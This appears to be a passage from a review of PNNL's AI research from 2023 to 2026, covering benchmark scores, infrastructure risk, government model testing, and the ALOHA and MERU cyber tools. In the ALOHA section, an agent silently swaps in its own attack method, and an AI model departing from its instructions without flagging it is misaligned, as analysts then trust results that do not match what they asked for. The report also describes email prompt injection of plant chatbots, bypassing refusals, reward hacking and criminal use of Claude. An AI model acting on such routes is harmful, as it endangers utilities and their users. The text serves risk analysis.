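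Anderson and colleagues say it remains unclear how much of this to show users. A full distribution over categories contains the most information, but an analyst with a long queue may not be able to use it. One question at the session was whether analysts need more training or developers need to build better displays. Anderson and colleagues think both are probably needed to some extent.

### Confidence in language models

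Language models that write answers pose a further problem because they can word the same answer in many ways. Wagle, Munikoti and colleagues (2023) studied this at PNNL in *Empirical Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Science*. They used ATLAS, a model that looks up relevant documents before it answers, and gave it 354 million passages from scientific papers to search.

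One of their two measures, semantic entropy, groups several of a model's answers to a question by meaning and calculates how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups. "Tokyo is Japan's capital" and "Japan's capital is Tokyo" fall into the same group, so a model that divides its probability only between those two wordings does not count as uncertain.

ATLAS's confidence was higher when its answers were wrong than when they were right, and training it on scientific papers did not help. An analyst who double-checked only its least confident answers would tend to check correct answers and miss errors. This may not hold for other models. The CrossCheck team had examined a model that finds answers in a given paragraph, and for every type of question its confidence was higher when it was right. ATLAS was also small, with 220 million parameters (the internal numbers that training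 adjusts).

### From NuclearQA to NuclearQAv2

PNNL also tested what language models know about nuclear science. For *Nuclear QA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023), experts wrote 100 new questions in physics, chemistry and related fields, about a third of them hard. Automatic scoring did not work well. For example, a program might give half marks for "H" (hydrogen) when the correct answer is "He" (helium). An expert therefore graded each answer from 1 (nonsense or off the subject) to 5 (correct).

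Meta's Llama 2 gave the most correct answers, with 27, followed by Galactica with 16, Flan-T5 with 13 and UnifiedQA with 5. Flan-T5 had the highest average grade, however, because many of its wrong answers were at least related to the question. Llama 2 gave 32 nonsensical answers. It sometimes invented multiple-choice options that were all wrong, or wrote its answer as an online chat under the usernames of real people. The largest of the four models had 7 billion parameters, and the team did not test GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, so the results understate what the best models of 2023 could do.

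In June 2026, researchers at Los Alamos published a larger successor, *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), with 1,239 questions drawn from a nuclear engineering textbook. Of these, 750 require a yes-or-no or true-or-false answer, 206 a number and 283 a few words. Experts wrote some of the yes-or-no questions, and Llama 3 70B generated the rest of them and all the short-answer questions. The team then filtered them by hand. A language model grades the short answers, and a numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 15% of the reference answer.

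| Model | Yes or no | Number | A few words | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 66.5% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 79.2% | 74.1% | 79.3% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 67.0% | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7% | 47.1% | 48.7% | 62.4% |
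| Amazon Nova Pro | 57.0% | 58.4% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 3.1% | 51.6% | 35.5% |

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that most models do best on the yes-or-no questions, but only three of the nine scored highest on them. Guessing also inflates these scores. A model that could answer 60% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 60% + 40%/2 = 80%, about the same as the best model. Mistral 7B scored worse than chance, perhaps because it often failed to answer in the required format.

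These scores are not comparable with those from 2023 because both the questions and the grading changed. None of the nine models is from Anthropic or Google. The benchmark also does not take confidence into account, so an analyst cannot use it to tell whether a model's wrong answers would be easy to spot.

The top four models scored within one percentage point of each other on the yes-or-no questions. They may all lack the same knowledge, or some of the reference answers may be wrong or ambiguous. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that using an older model to write the questions may have limited the questions' quality.

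## Language models, critical infrastructure and government testing, 2023 to 2026

NuclearQA tested how well language models answer questions. Organisations that use these models usually connect them to document archives, computer networks, industrial machinery or other systems, and a wrong output can then do harm before anyone has read it. From 2024, PNNL staff increasingly worked on these larger systems, some by advising on the risks and others by building their own.

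### AI in the office and the plant

A water or power company typically runs two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and records, while operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps. Companies usually separate the two with firewalls to keep an intruder who gets into the email system from reaching the pumps.

Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) argue in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that an AI system working across a plant's business and operational networks would give attackers more ways in than one confined to either. For example, if a company lets managers email a chatbot questions about live pump data, the chatbot needs access on both sides of the firewall between those networks. An outsider might then use a carefully worded email to trick it into revealing how the plant operates.

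The report came out of a June 2024 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two of its 15 authors work at PNNL: Marisa Decillis, an adviser on cyber resilience, and Luke Richards, first author of the comments to NIST. According to PNNL (2024), Richards helped write the technical details on systems that span IT and OT, and warned that these systems could leak information. Decillis pointed out that small utilities, especially rural ones, may be unable to hire AI specialists and may have to retrain their IT staff.

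Crichton and colleagues describe other ways for information to leak. An AI provider may store a utility's data on its own computers, or an employee may paste something sensitive into a chatbot. Preparing to use AI can also be risky, because a utility may have to map its own network to find out whether a tool would be useful, and that map would be valuable to an attacker.

The report is based on discussion and a review of government and academic documents, with no experiments. It found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT), so the leak that Richards described was a forecast. By December 2025, governments considered the subject practical enough for detailed advice. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, warns that models of industrial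 processes can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed.

Crichton and colleagues also point to a conflict between AI and the way utilities manage risk. Regulations tend to require that a system will or will not do something, but a model's output is probabilistic. If a model passes 1,000 realistic tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. At a 0.3% failure rate, a controller that makes a decision every minute would make about four wrong decisions a day. Better evidence requires far more tests in conditions close to the real ones, and the report recommends using test beds (working replicas of infrastructure) for this.

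### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to organise federal tests of AI models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the subjects the taskforce would cover, including nuclear security, biological and chemical security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Its members agreed to develop new tests, assess risks together and hold joint red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

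PNNL was one of ten national laboratories that joined the taskforce at the start. PNNL (2024) named two representatives: Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before release, and Hodas wanted to learn which safeguards new models might need.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept the taskforce, which had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026. That month, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which makes the tests more informative. When a model refuses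 a question about nuclear material, testers learn only that the refusal works, and they also need to know what information someone could get by bypassing it.

NIST credits these evaluations to CAISI. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The taskforce seems to have published no results under its own name, so outsiders cannot tell what PNNL contributed or which models its staff examined.

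Since then, the government has moved some of its testing out of public view. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Later that month, US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings, and asked them to let CAISI publish where possible.

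If CAISI did receive such an instruction, it has still published some work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's page under its current name, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The centre still leads unclassified evaluations, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The administration has been less open about the wider testing programme. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it declined to give a nonprofit key documents about its voluntary framework, despite an agreement in September that followed a lawsuit.

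A classified test is of little help to a utility deciding whether to use a model. The government may have good evidence that the model is unreliable, but the utility cannot see it or check whether the test conditions resembled those at its own plant.

### ALOHA

In January 2026, PNNL announced ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation), an AI agent for adversary emulation that uses Anthropic's language model, Claude. An agent is a model that acts through other software as well as writing text. Loc Truong, first author of the 2020 study of backdoors in image classifiers, led the team. The team also included Henry Kvinge, who worked on the 2023 study of attackers who control only some inputs.

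Defenders often learn about an attack from a written description, and someone then has to rebuild it. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) estimates that rebuilding a sophisticated attack can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Caldera, a free program from the nonprofit MITRE, automates part of the work, but staff still have to enter many settings by hand and fix errors.

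With ALOHA, the analyst describes the attack in plain English. According to Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense*, Claude then expands the description into a detailed sequence of steps, and Caldera runs them on an isolated test network. ALOHA checks whether each step had the intended effect and changes the next action if it did not. The analyst can then adjust the defences and replay the attack until satisfied.

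The analyst therefore chooses the attack and the defences and decides when to stop, but does not need to approve each step. Truong calls the process "click and go". This saves a lot of labour, but the same AI system both carries out the steps and judges whether they worked.

The main test took place on a model water treatment plant, one of several test platforms that PNNL runs for CISA. PNNL reports that defending the plant against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours with ALOHA, whereas most systems would typically have needed weeks just to reconstruct the attack. PNNL paid for the research through its own investment in generative AI, and Anthropic provided access to Claude.

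The "weeks" appear to be an estimate. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the time saving as PNNL's estimate and calls the work a proof of concept. Neither organisation describes timing a team of people as they rebuilt the same attack on the same plant.

The estimate would have to be far too high for ALOHA to have saved no time. If "weeks" means two 40-hour weeks for one person, ALOHA was about 27 times as fast. If a good team could do the job in three working days, ALOHA would still be eight times as fast. However, Anthropic says that PNNL's researchers built some of the agent's tools in advance, and it is unclear whether the three hours include any of that preparation. A utility with a different plant might have to repeat some of it.

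Truong attributes the difference partly to the speed of single actions, which may take ALOHA a millisecond and a person several minutes. Speed can account for only a small part of the difference, because a person taking five minutes a step would finish 100 steps in a little over eight hours. Most of the weeks must go into working out the steps and repairing the ones that fail, so ALOHA's accuracy matters most in that work.

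Small error rates add up over a long attack. If an agent carries out each step correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake in only about 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, the success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and about 90% of runs finish with no uncorrected errors. ALOHA's ability to correct itself is therefore essential, but neither PNNL nor Anthropic reports the number of runs, the share that succeeded or the number of errors that ALOHA missed.

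Anthropic reports that a tool the researchers had built to get past a security feature sometimes failed. In one run, Claude detected the failure and switched to a different known method, which worked. Anthropic presents this as resourcefulness, which it probably is when the task is to find weaknesses in a plant.

An agent that substitutes its own method is more of a problem in adversary emulation, because it re-creates a slightly different attack. If the defences stop that attack, the analyst may wrongly conclude that they would have stopped the original. ALOHA would be easier to rely on if it marked every departure from the attack description, and if someone compared its version of a well-documented attack with the original step by step.

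The test took place in summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic no longer counts among its frontier models. A newer model would probably be faster and make fewer mistakes, but it might also improvise more, so PNNL would need to repeat its checks whenever it changed models. Truong wants people to try ALOHA on other types of systems. Kristopher Willis, who works on the project, told Axios that the team also plans to use ALOHA to test newly discovered vulnerabilities and possible fixes.

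Axios suggests that ALOHA could help organisations that cannot afford conventional attack emulation, which would include the small utilities Decillis was worried about. These utilities would still need a safe place to run the attacks, and few small water companies are likely to own a replica of their plant.

The same abilities are useful to criminals. In May 2026, the security company Dragos reported that intruders had used Claude as their main technical tool against a Mexican water utility but failed to break into its operational systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

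### MERU and other cyber defence

PNNL also uses AI to protect its own network. MERU (Multimodal Entity Relationship Unification) is meant to help staff decide which known software flaws to fix first, since a large organisation always has more than its staff can fix at once. PNNL's *AI Effort Moves from Novelty to Front Lines* (2026) describes how MERU combines several cybersecurity databases and news of recent breaches with information about the laboratory's own computers.

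MERU stores this information as a knowledge graph, a network in which points represent items such as software flaws or attack methods, and lines represent the relations between them. If one database links a flaw to an attack method, and another links that method to a hacking group, the graph connects the flaw to the group. The AI also predicts links that are missing from the databases. PNNL's security staff receive the results several times a day.

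Mahantesh Halappanavar led the research, and the Energy Department's Office of Science funded it. The team first published the work about four years before MERU went into use. PNNL's IT staff evaluated it and then tried it on the laboratory's network. PNNL calls the early results promising and reports that staff identify the most pressing threats more quickly, but it gives no figures. It already offers MERU for licensing to other organisations.

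Joseph Aguayo, PNNL's deputy chief information security officer, says the aim is to find ten things to do today to protect the network. One could test whether MERU meets this aim by counting how many of the flaws attackers used over a year had appeared on its list in time. That count should be compared with the count for another method, such as a simple ranking by published severity scores. If attackers used 20 flaws, and MERU had listed 15 of them and the simple ranking 14, MERU would have added little, even if it worked quickly.

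PNNL's security staff chose to use MERU, which is modest evidence that it is useful. They would soon notice if it raised too many false alarms, but would take much longer to notice if it left a dangerous flaw off the list. Outsiders can influence some of the information MERU uses, such as news reports, so a full test would include an attacker who plants false stories.

ALOHA and MERU are good evidence that AI can save defenders time, but they don't show how often the AI is wrong or whether its users would notice. PNNL tried to measure both in its earlier studies of classifiers and calibration.

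In a third project, presented at a conference in January 2026, PNNL's Sayak Mukherjee and colleagues developed a way to train AI agents to defend a network by themselves. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulated network and receiving a score, called a reward, for the results. Experts find it hard to write good scoring rules, so the researchers described the simulation to a language model and had it design the rules. They did this for several types of attacker and defender and trained a set of defence strategies.

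The results suggest that rewards designed this way can produce effective defences against varied attackers, but the experiments took place only in simulation. A poor reward can also train an agent to behave in unwanted ways. For example, an agent that loses points only for successful intrusions might learn to disconnect every computer. The language model's rules can look sensible and still have this effect, so an agency would need to test the trained agent as well as read the rules.

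Another PNNL team at the conference presented Genie-CAT, a language-model system for protein design that reproduced hypotheses experts had already formed. This is weak validation, because those hypotheses may have been in the model's training data.

### The Genesis Mission

Most of PNNL's newest AI projects are meant to speed up science. The Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025, connects the Energy Department's supercomputers, instruments and data through AI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* that the goal is to double the productivity of US research within ten years. All 17 of the department's laboratories take part.

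PNNL (2026) describes three main projects. PNNL helps lead a network of automated biology laboratories in which AI proposes the next experiment. It also contributes to a national AI platform for power-grid operators, which the National Laboratory of the Rockies leads. PNNL leads the third project, which uses AI to analyse nuclear materials for the US weapons stockpile.

Grid operators can have as little as three hours to review data and make important decisions. The developers plan to train the grid model on control data, records of past emergencies and simulated stress tests. Operators will then test whether it helps with planning, forecasting and decisions. Real emergencies, like nuclear events, are rare, and a model that does well in simulations may do worse in a real emergency that differs from them.

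In the nuclear project, an AI agent will run electron microscopes, decide which images to take next and analyse them with little or no human involvement. PNNL has processed fewer than 10 samples of one important uranium alloy in the past three years. By the end of the project, it expects to analyse 10 every three months. The analyses will help show whether materials made by new methods behave like the old ones, so a consistent error by the agent could make a faulty material look sound. Experts could recheck a random share of the samples by hand, which the higher speed should make practical.

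PNNL also has some responsibility for the mission's methods. Corley co-leads ModCon, an effort across the laboratories to build self-improving AI systems for science. PNNL (2026) says it is also developing governance frameworks for responsible use. At a conference in May, PNNL's Tom Grimes presented lessons from more than 50 of its generative AI projects, including some in nuclear security and grid modernisation.

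Livermore introduced Mjölnir in April 2026 as a testing platform where utilities and vendors can upload AI models for the grid. Edwards reports that it measures how likely each model is to behave unsafely, expose private data or degrade under attack. Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) looks for weaknesses in AI systems, according to ORNL's *AI for national security*. That makes it closer to PNNL's work on image classifiers than to a service for utilities.
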